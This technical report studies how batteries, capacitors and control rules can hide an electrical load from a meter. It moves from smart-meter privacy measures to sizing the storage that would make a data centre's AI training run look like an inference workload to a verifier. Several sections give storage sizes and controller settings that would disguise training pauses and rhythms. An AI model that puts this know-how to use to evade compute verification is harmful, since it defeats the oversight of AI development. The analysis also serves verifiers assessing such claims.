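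$$P(Y\in R\mid x)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(Y\in R\mid x').$$

With ε = 0, the change has no effect on the readings. With ε = 0.1, an observer who knows everything else about the household can correctly guess whether somebody used the oven at most 52.5% of the time, and with ε = 1, at most 73%. Unlike leakage rate, differential privacy does not allow a rule to reveal a lot on rare occasions, even if it reveals little the rest of the time.

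### What a perfectly flat reading reveals

A battery large enough to keep the meter reading constant would remove every step change in power that monitoring software looks for. Giaconi and colleagues point out that the reading would then reveal only the household's long-term average consumption. Definitions of indistinguishability differ widely in how they treat that average.

Suppose the meter reports every five minutes and shows the same value all day. If that value could be anything from 0 to 10 kW in steps of 0.1 kW, the record can reveal at most log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. Over the day's 288 readings, this is a leakage rate of 0.023 bits per reading, and it approaches zero as the record gets longer. Another common score, the variance of the readings around a constant target, is zero if the target is the flat value. By both scores, the load looks very well hidden.

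If workload A is flattened to its average of 1.0 kW and workload B to its average of 1.2 kW, one reading identifies the workload with certainty, so the total variation distance between their profiles is 1. If the averages are equal, the distance is 0 and the observer can only guess. Differential privacy likewise fails for every finite ε if the changes to be hidden include a change in the average, and otherwise holds with ε = 0.

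A low leakage rate can't show that two workloads are indistinguishable, because identifying which of the two is running takes only one bit of information. A day of 288 readings can reveal that bit with certainty while leaking an average of only 1/288 of a bit per reading. A low rate can still protect the details of what a household does from hour to hour.

### The smallest battery

Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, worked out how little a given battery has to leak. Their simplest case is a household that uses either 0 or 1 unit of energy in each time step, with equal probability and independently of the past. The battery holds one unit, so its charge *S* is 0 or 1, and the meter reading *Y* must also be 0 or 1. Without losses, the charge changes by the reading minus the demand:

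$$S_{t+1}=S_t+Y_t-X_t.$$

| Charge before | Demand | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

If the controller never uses the battery, the reading equals the demand and leaks 1 bit per step, which is everything.

The controller could instead ignore the demand and look only at the battery, buying a unit when it is empty and nothing when it is full. This always satisfies the table, and each reading is independent of the demand in the same step. However, the readings still reveal all of the demand, one step late. If the battery starts empty and the demand is 0, 1, 1, 0, the readings are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which match the demand after the first reading. Each reading shows how full the battery is, and the change in charge shows what the household used. Over *T* steps the leakage rate is at least 1 − 1/*T*, so it approaches 1 bit. The first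 version of Koo and colleagues' controller had the same fault.

A controller leaks less information if it tosses a fair coin whenever the table allows two readings than if it uses best effort, the rule that repeats the last reading whenever it can. Varodayan and Khisti simulated a million steps of the coin-toss rule and estimated a leakage of 0.50 bits per step, 26% less than the 0.68 bits for best effort. They also tried a household that used a unit 89% of the time, whose demand contains only 0.50 bits per step. In that case, best effort leaked 0.31 bits and the best random rule they found leaked 0.23, again 26% less.

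Li, Khisti and Mahajan proved that 0.5 bits is the minimum for the equal-chance household, even for a controller with a record of the entire past. Their derivation uses *W* = *S* − *X*, the charge that would remain if the battery met the demand alone. The controller must buy a unit if *W* is −1, cannot buy one if *W* is 1, and can choose whether to buy one if *W* is 0.

After the purchase, the new charge is *S′* = *W* + *Y*. With the coin-toss rule, a reading of 1 comes equally often from *W* = −1, which leaves the battery empty, and from *W* = 0, which leaves it full. The same is true of a reading of 0. The observer therefore never learns how full the battery is, and the leakage in each step is

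$$I(W;Y)=H(W)-H(W\mid Y)=H(W)-H(S'\mid Y)=H(W)-H(S).$$

The middle step works because *W* and *S′* differ only by *Y*, which the observer knows. The last step works because the new charge is independent of the reading and has the same distribution as the old charge. Once *X* is known, *S* − *X* is exactly as uncertain as *S*, so the result also equals *I*(*S* − *X*; *X*).

In this case *W* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The charge has an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 0.5 bits.

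The same expression gives the minimum for any demand that is independent from step to step:

$$J^*=\min_{\theta}\{H(S-X)-H(S)\}.$$

Here θ is the probability distribution of the battery's charge, which the controller can influence. For example, with six identical devices that are each on half the time and a battery that holds five units, the best distribution keeps the battery at two or three units 44% of the time and empty or full 21% of the time. *H*(*S* − *X*) is then 2.98 bits and *H*(*S*) is 2.52 bits, so the leakage is 0.46 bits per step, out of the 2.33 bits in the demand. A sixth unit of storage lowers the leakage to 0.38 bits.

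The best rule produces readings with exactly the same statistics as the demand. This matters to a verifier because the rule hides when a household uses electricity but not what kind of household it is. If one household uses a unit half the time and another uses one 89% of the time, and both hide their loads with the best rule for their own demand, an observer can tell them apart just as easily as if neither had a battery.

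### How leakage falls with capacity

Suppose the battery holds *m* units, and the controller keeps its charge equally likely to be at any of the *m* + 1 levels from 0 to *m*. The demand is still 0 or 1 with equal chance. *W* then takes each of the *m* values from 0 to *m* − 1 with probability 1/(*m* + 1), and each of the extremes, −1 and *m*, with half that probability. The leakage is

$$H(W)-H(S)=\left[\log_2(m+1)+\frac{1}{m+1}\right]-\log_2(m+1)=\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

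This is an upper bound on the minimum, because a uniform charge is usually not the best choice. Setting the derivative of *H*(*S* − *X*) − *H*(*S*) to zero gives the exact minimum for this demand:

$$J^*=-\log_2\cos\frac{\pi}{m+3}.$$

| Battery capacity (units) | Leakage with uniform charge (bits per step) | Minimum leakage (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.306 |
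| 3 | 0.250 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0007 |

The minimum is lower because the battery spends more time near half full, where the controller can either charge or discharge it. For large batteries, the minimum is inversely proportional to the square of the capacity.

Li, Khisti and Mahajan also considered a demand that can take any value between 0 and 1. With a battery ten times as large as the highest demand in one step, a uniform charge leaks 0.072 bits per step, and they showed that no rule can leak less than 0.007 bits. They did not determine where in that range the minimum lies.

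These figures depend on the demand being independent from one step to the next. In Arrieta and Esnaola (2017), in *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel*, the demand can follow any pattern at all. Their controller divides time into blocks and holds the reading at either zero or the peak demand for a whole block, so each block can reveal at most one bit. If the battery holds β units and the peak demand is α units per step, a suitable rule leaks at most

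$$\frac{1}{\lfloor(\beta+1)/\alpha\rfloor}$$

bits per step, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a peak of 1 unit this is 1/(β + 1), the same as the uniform battery. However, the controller has to know how much energy the next block will need before the block begins.

Arrieta and Esnaola also found loads whose information leakage no battery-control rule can reduce. Suppose a battery holds five units and a household uses either nothing or 1 unit per step for six steps at a time. A busy block uses six units more than a quiet one, which is more than the battery can absorb. Anyone reading the meter can therefore tell the two apart from the block's total, and all the information in the load leaks, at 1/6 of a bit per step. With the same battery, a demand that was independent from step to step could leak as little as 0.114 bits per step. As with Koo and colleagues' simulation, a figure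 calculated for independent demand is probably too optimistic for a real house.

A load whose average is close to zero or to its peak is easier to protect because it carries less information. For a household that averages a tenth of its peak demand, Arrieta and Esnaola's long-run bound is about 47% of the general one.

The next value of a perfectly regular load is always predictable, so its entropy per step and its leakage rate are both zero, even without a battery. Li, Khisti and Mahajan set the predictable part of the demand aside for this reason, saying that it doesn't affect privacy. That is reasonable if the observer already knows the household's routine. But a verifier looking for a training run wants to know whether the load has a regular rhythm at all, and a steady, completely visible rhythm of training iterations would count as close to perfect privacy if measured by leakage rate.

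### How small differences add up

An observer who can barely tell two workloads apart from one reading may be almost certain after a week. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence describes how fast this happens. If B is the declared workload and A is the one actually running, the divergence is

$$D(P_B\,\|\,P_A)=\sum_y P_B(y)\ln\frac{P_B(y)}{P_A(y)}.$$

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Divergences from independent readings add up. If the observer fixes the false-alarm probability and collects *n* readings, the probability of a miss eventually falls roughly as

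$$e^{-nD}.$$

This is the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Li, Oechtering and Gündüz extended it to controllers with memory, whose readings depend on one another, by using the average divergence per step over a long record.

Suppose load hiding has reduced the divergence to 0.01 nats per five-minute window. A day has 288 windows, so the divergence adds up to 2.9 nats. By the asymptotic rule, the observer would miss a hidden workload about 6% of the time after one day.

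The rule ignores factors that matter in short records, so it flatters the observer. To see by how much, suppose that the readings have normally distributed noise and that the workloads differ only slightly in their average. A divergence of 0.01 nats then means a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, and the probabilities can be calculated exactly:

| Length of record | Right guesses between A and B | Misses with 5% false alarms | Misses by the asymptotic rule |
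|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53% | 93% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 88% | 89% |
| 1 day | 88% | 23% | 6% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | about 1 in 800,000 | about 1 in 600 million |

After one day, the observer would miss 23% of hidden workloads, or 47% if the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 1%. After a week, misses would be extremely rare in both cases.

If the observer wants to keep both kinds of error low, the total error falls at a slower rate, called the Chernoff information, which is a quarter of the KL divergence in this example.

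By Pinsker's inequality, an operator can keep the best observer's success rate below 55% by keeping the total divergence below 0.02 nats. Spread over a 30-day month of five-minute readings, that allows about 2.3 millionths of a nat per reading. If the readings fluctuate with a standard deviation of 500 kW, the average power of the two workloads has to match within about 1 kW to stay under that limit. This assumes the noise in each reading is independent. Slowly drifting noise would allow a larger difference.

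### Differentially private batteries

Zhao, Jung and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving differential privacy of data disclosure in the smart grid*, showed that the battery rules available at the time could not guarantee differential privacy. A rule without randomness fails because each load produces only one record, so a small change in the load can drop a record's probability from one to zero, which no finite ε allows.

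Some random rules also fail. Random charging in 1 kW steps can make a 1.3 kW load read as 1 kW, but never a 2.3 kW load, so a reading of 1 kW rules out the higher load. Zhao and colleagues proposed a random rule that gives the guarantee, and a version that adapts to circumstances and constraints.

No rule can give the guarantee for every load. Without losses, the energy on the meter equals the energy the household used plus the change in the battery's charge, and that change can't exceed the capacity. If two loads differ by more than the capacity and the observer knows the starting charge, they have no possible meter record in common. If the observer doesn't know the starting charge, the same is true when the loads differ by more than twice the capacity. A battery smaller than 1.25 kWh therefore can't hide an oven's use of 2.5 kWh from an observer who knows what everything else in the house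 used, however the controller randomises.

Batteries are also poorly suited to the usual way of achieving differential privacy, which is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise has no upper limit, so it eventually exceeds the power the battery can deliver. Its effect on the charge also accumulates. Independent noise of 0.5 kW in every five-minute window shifts the charge by about 0.04 kWh at a time, so the typical total shift is 0.7 kWh after a day and 3.9 kWh after a month. The controller has to correct the charge to keep the battery from filling up or running out, and a careless correction reveals the load. Giaconi and colleagues describe a design that also adds noise to the energy used for recharging.

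The guarantee also weakens as the change to be hidden affects more readings. If a rule gives ε = 0.1 for each five-minute reading, and the change affects every reading in a day, the general guarantee for the day is only ε = 28.8, which is practically no protection. The guarantee is therefore more useful for hiding a brief event than a workload that runs for weeks.

### Why privacy scores disagree

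Arzamasov and colleagues compared battery rules and found no overall winner, and even small changes to a score could reverse a ranking. Lazy charging came last of seven when they applied the coefficient of determination to the changes between readings, but second when they applied it to the readings themselves. One version of lazy stepping came sixth by one variant of mutual information and first by another, although the variants differed only in how finely they divided the changes and whether they took account of the order.

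Part of the reason is that some scores ignore timing. KL divergence can compare how often each power level occurs in the load and in the reading, regardless of whether those levels occur at the same moments. As Arzamasov and colleagues point out, the score then indicates no privacy if the load and the reading have the same distribution, even if they are completely independent. In the binary example, the rule with the lowest possible leakage produces readings with exactly the same distribution as the demand, so its divergence would be zero, the worst possible score.

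KL divergence is still the right way to compare the readings from workload A with those from workload B. Comparing one household's load with its own reading doesn't measure how distinguishable two workloads are.

*Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* tested the five scores that had met most of its basic requirements. Only two, a form of mutual information and the closely related conditional entropy, agreed well enough to be interchangeable. The researchers invented a household with four devices that take turns, each running for six hours and drawing power within its own 1 kW range. One hiding rule chose readings at random from all four ranges. Another stayed within the range of the device that was on. Two more swapped some of the ranges, so that one device looked like another.

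An observer who knows about the swap can reverse it. Mutual information reflected this. It was 2 bits for all three rules that gave the device away and 0.04 bits for the fully random one. The coefficient of determination, for which 0 means no visible relationship, was 0.88 for the rule without a swap but only 0.07 for one of the swaps. A household that relied on this coefficient would think it was well protected, even though anyone who found out how its controller worked could identify the device.

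The researchers recommend the best-performing form of mutual information, but only for hiding appliance use. This measure compares each reading with the load at the same moment and treats the moments as independent. In the binary example, the controller that uses only the battery's state would get a perfect score of zero, although its readings repeat the whole load one step late.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate from real data. The usual method sorts the readings into bins. For half-hourly data from Irish homes and businesses, the median estimate was 0.05 with ten bins, 0.14 with twenty and 0.32 with forty. A method based on neighbouring data points was more accurate on synthetic data with a known answer, but on real data it sometimes gave negative values, which are meaningless. A reported leakage of 0.1 bits may therefore depend as much on the choice of bins as on the battery.

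A claim that a load is hidden means little unless it states the conditions. A verifier who reads that "the battery cut mutual information by 80%" still doesn't know whether training looks different from inference. A useful claim would be that an observer who knows the control rule and the battery's capacity, and takes a reading every second for a month, can tell this training job from that inference job at most 55% of the time.

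Experiments alone can't show that two power profiles are indistinguishable. If an attack guesses correctly 80% of the time, the total variation distance must be at least 0.6, so the workloads are distinguishable. But when an attack does no better than chance, a better one may still succeed. To rule that out, the operator needs a limit on how different the two sets of readings can be, and that limit depends on the physical properties of the loads and the storage.

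## How much storage it takes to make one data-centre profile look like another

A training run's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts every second as it iterates, but a few kilowatt-hours of storage are enough to remove those swings. Hiding the ordinary daily rise and fall in demand at the same site takes more than a hundred megawatt-hours. A simple rule explains the difference and also shows what no battery can hide.

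### The sizing rule

Suppose an operator wants the facility meter to show a target profile *r*(*t*) while the computers draw *d*(*t*). The target could be a flat line or a copy of the power an inference site would draw. The running total of true power minus target power is

$$D(t)=\int_0^t \left[d(s)-r(s)\right]ds.$$

If the store has no losses, the energy in it at any moment is its starting charge minus *D*(*t*). That can't fall below zero or rise above the capacity. The smallest capacity *C* and power rating *P* that will work are therefore

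$$C=\max_t D(t)-\min_t D(t),\qquad P=\max_t |d(t)-r(t)|.$$

For example, suppose a load draws 100 MW for two seconds and 70 MW for one second, and the target is a steady 90 MW. The running total of load minus target is 10 MJ after the first second, 20 MJ after the second and zero after the third. The store needs a capacity of 20 MJ (5.6 kWh) and a power rating of 20 MW, and it must start fully charged.

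No control software can match the target exactly with less storage, because the surplus energy has nowhere else to go. But the operator chooses the target, and needs much less storage if the running total of the difference between actual and target power stays close to zero.

This matters when the declared workload is random, as inference is, because the operator only has to produce days that look typical, not copy a particular day. Suppose the operator knows the training run's power in advance and has a battery large enough to turn it into 90% of the declared workload's possible records. It can then pick at random from those records. The other 10% never appear, so the total variation distance from real inference is 0.1, and the best observer guesses right 55% of the time.

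### The average stays where it is

As with a household battery, the metered energy over any window of length *T* can differ from the true energy by at most the capacity. The averages therefore satisfy

$$|\bar u-\bar d|\le \frac{C}{T}.$$

A 10 MWh battery can shift average power draw by 10 MW over an hour, 0.42 MW over a day and 14 kW over a 30-day month. If a training run averages 90 MW and the declared inference workload averages 80 MW, the battery can cover the 10 MW gap for one hour. After that, the operator has to change the true load, for example by running fewer chips, or use another source of power behind the meter. A dummy load would help in the opposite case, where the hidden workload draws less than the declared one.

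The limit holds for every battery technology and controller. It also doesn't depend on how finely the meter samples, so a verifier could apply it to daily totals.

### A 100 MW site

The simplest model of a training run alternates between two power levels. If the swing between them is *A*, the compute phase takes up a share ρ of each cycle and the cycle lasts *T*, the average is ρ*A* above the lower level. During the compute phase, the load exceeds the average by *A*(1 − ρ) for a time ρ*T*, so a flat target needs a capacity of

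$$C=A\,\rho(1-\rho)\,T.$$

The following figures are illustrative calculations for an invented 100 MW site. Its training run draws 100 MW for 65% of each cycle and 70 MW for the rest, an average of 89.5 MW. The other features are examples of what an operator might want to add to or remove from a profile.

| Feature to remove or imitate | Capacity | Power rating |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW swing once a second (1 Hz) | 1.9 kWh | 19.5 MW |
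| 30 MW swing every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz) | 38 kWh | 19.5 MW |
| Five-minute pause that lowers the load by 50 MW | 4.2 MWh | 50 MW |
| Daily sinusoid of ±20 MW | 153 MWh | 20 MW |
| 1 MW difference in average, for 30 days | 720 MWh | 1 MW |

Slow features need the most storage capacity. The daily curve needs about 80,000 times as much capacity as the one-second swing but almost the same power rating. When several features occur together, the sum of their capacities is always enough. For the first four features in the table, the sum is 157 MWh, nearly all of it for the daily curve.

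Under this rule, the storage needed depends only on the difference between the load and the target. Making a steady training run look as if it follows users' waking hours therefore takes the same 153 MWh as flattening an inference site that does follow them. An operator with one site of each kind could instead give both a ±10 MW daily curve, which would take about 76 MWh at each site. It could also slow the training run at night, which takes no storage but reduces the amount of computation done.

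The fast features need only a small store, but a lot of energy passes through it. The 1.9 kWh store fully charges and discharges 86,400 times a day, so it delivers 164 MWh daily, slightly more than the 153 MWh store does for the daily curve. Losses and wear depend partly on this throughput, so they don't shrink with the capacity.

### Losses and forecasts

If the store returns 90% of the energy it takes in, the one-second example can't hold the meter at 89.5 MW for long. The meter has to read about 90.2 MW to keep the store from running down, and the extra 0.7 MW adds 17 MWh of consumption a day. An operator who wants to match another workload's average has to allow for this increase.

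Operators also avoid filling or emptying a battery completely. *Multi-Timescale Deliverability of Shared Hybrid Storage for AI Data Center Campuses* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lithium-ion battery that stores 95% of the energy it receives and is kept between 20% and 90% full. With that efficiency and charge range, a battery would need a nominal capacity of 5.7 MWh, instead of 4.2 MWh, to absorb the five-minute pause.

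The sizing rule also assumes that the battery starts with the right charge, which depends on what the load does next. To absorb a pause at any moment, the battery must always have 4.2 MWh of free space. Afterwards it must discharge this energy, for example at about 0.4 MW for ten hours. If a fault causes the pause and the repair takes longer than expected, the battery fills up and the meter shows the whole 50 MW drop at once. An operator can plan for checkpoints, because it decides when they happen, but not for faults.

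Errors in the target build up too. If the operator sets a flat target 1 MW too high, a half-full 10 MWh battery fills in five hours. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (Ko, Zhu and Shim, 2025) reports this kind of drift in simulation. The storage stayed close to its initial charge for ten minutes, but drifted towards its upper limit over a longer training profile. Ko, Zhu and Shim corrected the drift by adjusting the target, mostly in idle periods. This changes the metered power, and the simulated grid's frequency deviated slightly at those times.

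A controller can do without a forecast if the meter is allowed to follow the load slowly. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, worked out the storage such a filter needs for any load. If the load can move by at most Δ*P*, the filter responds at a rate ω per second, and the operator is willing to use a fraction γ of the battery, the capacity must be at least

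$$E=\frac{\Delta P}{\gamma\,\omega}.$$

The worst case is a load that jumps from one extreme to the other and stays there, because the battery has to supply or absorb the difference until the metered power catches up. If the site's load can fall from 100 to 30 MW, the filter responds at 0.1 per second and the whole battery is usable, the filter needs 194 kWh of storage. It would shrink a 30 MW swing to about 0.7 MW if the swing repeats every second, but only to about 13 MW if it repeats every 20 seconds.

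Reducing the 20-second swing to 0.3 MW would take a much slower filter and 8.8 MWh of storage, while the sizing rule gives 38 kWh for removing the same swing completely. The filter needs the extra capacity because the load might stop repeating. A controller that learns the timing of the swing can work with far less storage, as long as it has some other way to handle an interruption.

### Capacitors and batteries in the rack

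The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs, stores energy in its power supplies. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, capacitors fill about half the volume of each supply and store 65 joules per GPU. When NVIDIA compared the new supplies with older ones while training a language model called Megatron, the new ones cut peak demand on the grid by 30% and made the fast fluctuations much smaller.

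Whether 65 J per GPU is enough to flatten a one-second cycle depends on the size of the swing. If the 100 MW site has 50,000 GPUs, each accounts for 2 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, and the 30 MW swing is 600 W per GPU. Flattening that swing takes 600 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 137 J per GPU, more than twice what the capacitors hold. At best, they would reduce the swing to about 314 W per GPU, or nearly 16 MW at the facility meter.

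The same capacitors could remove this swing completely if it repeated at least 2.1 times a second. They would be less effective against a deeper swing. If the power per GPU dropped by 1,500 W once a second, flattening the swing would take 341 J of storage per GPU.

The measured 30% cut is consistent with this. At 2 kW per GPU, supplying 30% of the power uses up 65 J in about 0.11 seconds, so the peaks in NVIDIA's test were presumably short. The profile can also remain uneven after the peaks are lowered. NVIDIA uses other features for the start and end of a job. These are a gradually rising power cap and a mode in which the GPUs burn power without doing useful work.

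A battery in the rack can cover much slower changes. Jensen and colleagues used about $3,500 of parts to build a prototype that buffers up to 10 kW. It measures the load and charges or discharges the battery to oppose any change, so the training software doesn't need to be modified. In a laboratory test with a programmable load, the power drawn from the supply never changed by more than 10% of the rated power per second.

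By their own formula, that filter needs at most 28 Wh of storage. The prototype's battery holds 7.4 kWh, more than 250 times as much. Wear is one reason for a larger battery, since deep discharges age the cells faster. Power is probably the other, because drawing 10 kW would empty even the 7.4 kWh pack in about 45 minutes, which is already a fairly fast discharge.

This spare capacity could matter a lot to a verifier, because equipment that an operator buys to protect the grid from second-by-second swings could, with different settings, hide much longer events. Ten thousand such units would buffer 100 MW, hold 74 MWh and cost $35 million in parts at the prototype's price. A single setting in the control loop determines how slowly the metered power follows the load. If the operator used 80% of the 74 MWh and the load could change by up to 70 MW, the filter could have a time constant of about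 50 minutes. It would then reduce the five-minute, 50 MW pause to a dip of less than 5 MW.

### Site batteries and where to put them

Much larger batteries stand outside the building. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Tesla argues that its batteries can respond over milliseconds, seconds or minutes, whereas capacitor banks can't smooth a load over seconds.

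Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of $38–80 million for a 100 MW battery that can run for two hours. It would store 200 MWh, more than enough for the ±20 MW daily curve. A four-hour version would cost $76–157 million. To flatten the one-second swing, a two-hour battery would need a power rating of 19.5 MW, which would give it 39 MWh of capacity, about 20,000 times what the swing requires.

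Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, describe four layers of storage:

| Layer | Typical equipment | Response or duration | Typical power rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Capacitors | Milliseconds or less | Watts to kilowatts |
| Rack or server | Batteries, supercapacitors | Milliseconds to seconds | Kilowatts to tens of kilowatts |
| Facility | Uninterruptible power supplies | Under 20 milliseconds for backup, 0.5–10 seconds for fast grid support | Hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts |
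| Site or grid | Large battery installations | Minutes to hours | Megawatts to gigawatts |

These are typical roles rather than physical limits. A site battery with a fast inverter, for example, can respond well within a second. An uninterruptible power supply already contains a battery, but it usually lasts only minutes and is mainly meant to keep the servers running when the grid fails. Using it to hide a load would leave less energy for an outage.

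Choukse and colleagues recommend putting the storage that absorbs fast power swings in the rack, because storage further upstream leaves the equipment in between exposed to changing power and voltage. A rack also already has an AC-DC converter, and if one rack's storage fails, the total is hardly affected. Central storage usually benefits from swings in different loads partly cancelling out, but this doesn't happen in a synchronous training job, where the power draw of all the racks rises and falls together.

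They don't recommend rack storage for everything, because low-frequency power swings are harder to filter than high-frequency ones, and covering a whole ramp at the start or end of a job would take a lot of expensive capacity that is rarely used. They would handle ramps with the GPUs' own power controls, including power floors, and consider adding large site batteries for future clusters.

Where the storage sits also determines which meters still show the original load. The system in *EasyRider* sits between a rack and the cable that supplies its row, so every meter upstream of the rack shows a smoothed profile. A battery next to the substation changes the reading at the grid connection but not at a meter inside the building. A verifier who relies on one facility meter therefore has to either know about all the storage behind it or meter closer to the chips.

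Meng and colleagues simulated a campus of four facilities that shared a 3 MW, 6 MWh battery and a 2 MW, 0.5 MWh flywheel, which stores energy in a spinning mass. Sharing the equipment cut the campus's five-minute deviations from its recent average by 57%, while splitting it among the buildings cut them by 62%.

The split version passed about twice as much energy through the storage, because one building's battery could charge while another's discharged. This raised conversion losses by 0.48 MWh a day, almost exactly the further reduction in deviation. The extra losses seem to have worked like a small dummy load, raising the campus's draw when it would otherwise have been too low.

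### Why simulations combine two kinds of storage

A supercapacitor can deliver high power within milliseconds and withstand a great many charge cycles, but it holds little energy. A battery holds far more but usually responds more slowly, and cycling wears it out. Several recent simulations therefore use a supercapacitor for fast changes in load and a battery for slow ones.

*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) models a 50 MW site with a 30 MW, 7 MWh battery and a 15 MW, 50 kWh supercapacitor. The load strayed from its average by up to about 18 MW. A fixed rule that split the load at 0.5 Hz left a ripple with a typical size (root mean square) of 1.36 MW and a full range of 11.5 MW. The biggest errors came when a phase of the workload started or ended.

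They then trained a neural network to correct the rule using a preview of the next 0.64 seconds of load. This cut the typical ripple to about 0.3 MW and the full range to about 5 MW. The supercapacitor had gradually lost charge under the fixed rule, and the correction stopped this. But the preview was perfect because it came straight from the simulated load, and the target was the exact average over the 700-second run, which a real controller couldn't know beforehand.

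A data centre's operator has some of this information, since it schedules the jobs and can measure when each iteration begins. The timing still has to be very accurate. If the compensation for a 1 Hz oscillation is 20 milliseconds early or late, about 13% of the oscillation remains, or nearly 4 MW of a 30 MW swing. Iterations that vary in length because of network congestion would make this harder.

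Ko and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the load from recent measurements, so that the supercapacitor can respond early to a steep ramp. They used a 30 MW battery and a 10 MW supercapacitor to compensate for a 50 MW load deviation with a main cycle of 20 seconds. The metered power stayed nearly constant for most of the run, but during ramps the supercapacitor reached its power limit and the grid briefly had to supply the rest. The equipment lacked power rather than energy, so more energy capacity wouldn't have solved this.

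Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System*, used no forecast. Their battery could deliver 40 MW and store between 4 and 36 MWh, and their supercapacitor could deliver 20 MW and store between 0.03 and 0.27 MWh. They tuned the controller on ten simulated loads and tested it on others. In the test they show in detail, the load ranged from 75 to 160 MW, and the storage kept the metered power mostly between 120 and 130 MW, though it briefly left that range during large bursts.

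The load included a 20 MW oscillation at 0.5 Hz, which the controller reduced to less than 1 MW. When the researchers stopped penalising that frequency during tuning, general smoothing still removed most of the oscillation but left a visible remnant in the spectrum. An operator who wants to hide a known frequency can therefore tune the controller to suppress it. The simulation took only four steps a second, so it can't represent anything faster than 2 Hz and may miss sharp edges at the start and end of each phase.

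### Delays and the ripple they leave

Storage that responds late leaves some of the load's swing uncovered, however large its capacity. If the store copies an oscillation of frequency *f* perfectly but with a delay τ, the share that remains is

$$2\,|\sin(\pi f\tau)|.$$

If the storage responds 10 milliseconds late, 6% of a 1 Hz oscillation and 31% of a 5 Hz one remain. Above about 17 Hz, the late correction can make the ripple bigger than it would be without storage. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, 62% of the 1 Hz oscillation remains, and the correction can make the ripple bigger above 1.7 Hz.

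Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, simulated a 300 MW battery whose controller received measurements of the load current 9 to 11 milliseconds late. Copying the late current directly didn't work. Mains current completes 60 cycles a second, so a 10-millisecond delay is more than half a cycle and put the battery's current badly out of step. A predictor that advanced the signal reduced the power range from 375 to 47 MW and the fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz by 95%.

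The remaining fluctuations were relatively stronger at high frequencies. Ripple fell by only 68% between 5 and 10 Hz and grew by 24% between 10 and 30 Hz. Between 30 and 60 Hz it became nearly ten times as large, though from a very low level. With two other training profiles, ripple between 10 and 30 Hz fell by 77%. Whether storage adds fast ripple therefore depends on the load and the controller.

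Many battery plants have longer delays, because a central controller sends commands to dozens or hundreds of inverters. *Mitigating Rapid AI Data Center Power Fluctuations with Grid-Forming Battery Storage*, a related conference paper by Lyu, Du and colleagues, cites typical total delays of about 450 milliseconds for plants built before 2015, 200 milliseconds around 2020 and 100 milliseconds for recent ones.

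The simulated inverters were grid-forming, meaning each maintains voltage and frequency itself. Such inverters can respond to part of a load change without waiting for a command, so the delay formula doesn't apply to them directly. Smoothing worked with delays of up to 100 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, one of the two control schemes became unstable and added oscillations. With no delay, the better scheme cut the power swing by about 77% on a fairly weak grid but only 54% on a strong one, even though the battery's rating was larger than the variable part of the load.

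Meng and colleagues measured the effect of delay separately. Their flywheel began to respond after 35 milliseconds and reached 95% of the requested power after 135. Their battery began after 70 milliseconds and reached 95% after 270. Together they cut the fast deviations by 67%, whereas the same equipment with an instant response would have cut them by 94%. The test covered only two-second windows and swings of up to 43 kW, so it is better evidence about delay than about hiding a large training run.

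| Simulation | Storage | Load without storage | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 30 MW battery, 15 MW supercapacitor | Up to about 18 MW from the average | Range of 11.5 MW with a fixed rule, about 5 MW with a perfect preview |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 40 MW battery, 20 MW supercapacitor | 75–160 MW, including 20 MW at 0.5 Hz | Mostly 120–130 MW, under 1 MW at 0.5 Hz |
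| Lyu and colleagues | 300 MW battery | Range of 375 MW | Range of 47 MW |
| Meng and colleagues | 3 MW battery, 2 MW flywheel | Fast swings of up to 43 kW | 33% of the total fast deviation |

These results aren't directly comparable, because the loads, time steps and measures differ. But all these systems had far more energy capacity than an ideal store would need for the fast swings, and none flattened the meter reading. The remaining ripple came mainly from response times, power limits and forecasting. Working sites have provided less evidence, though Lyu and colleagues mention one manufacturer's installation that reduced power variability by 70%.

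### Wear and capital cost

Flattening the 1 Hz, 30 MW swing at the illustrative site would pass about 328 MWh through the storage every day, counting both charging and discharging. For a 7 MWh battery, that equals 23 full cycles a day. Each 1 Hz cycle would use less than 0.03% of the battery's capacity. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that an oversized battery lasts much longer under such shallow cycling, but they note that the effect on battery life needs further experiments.

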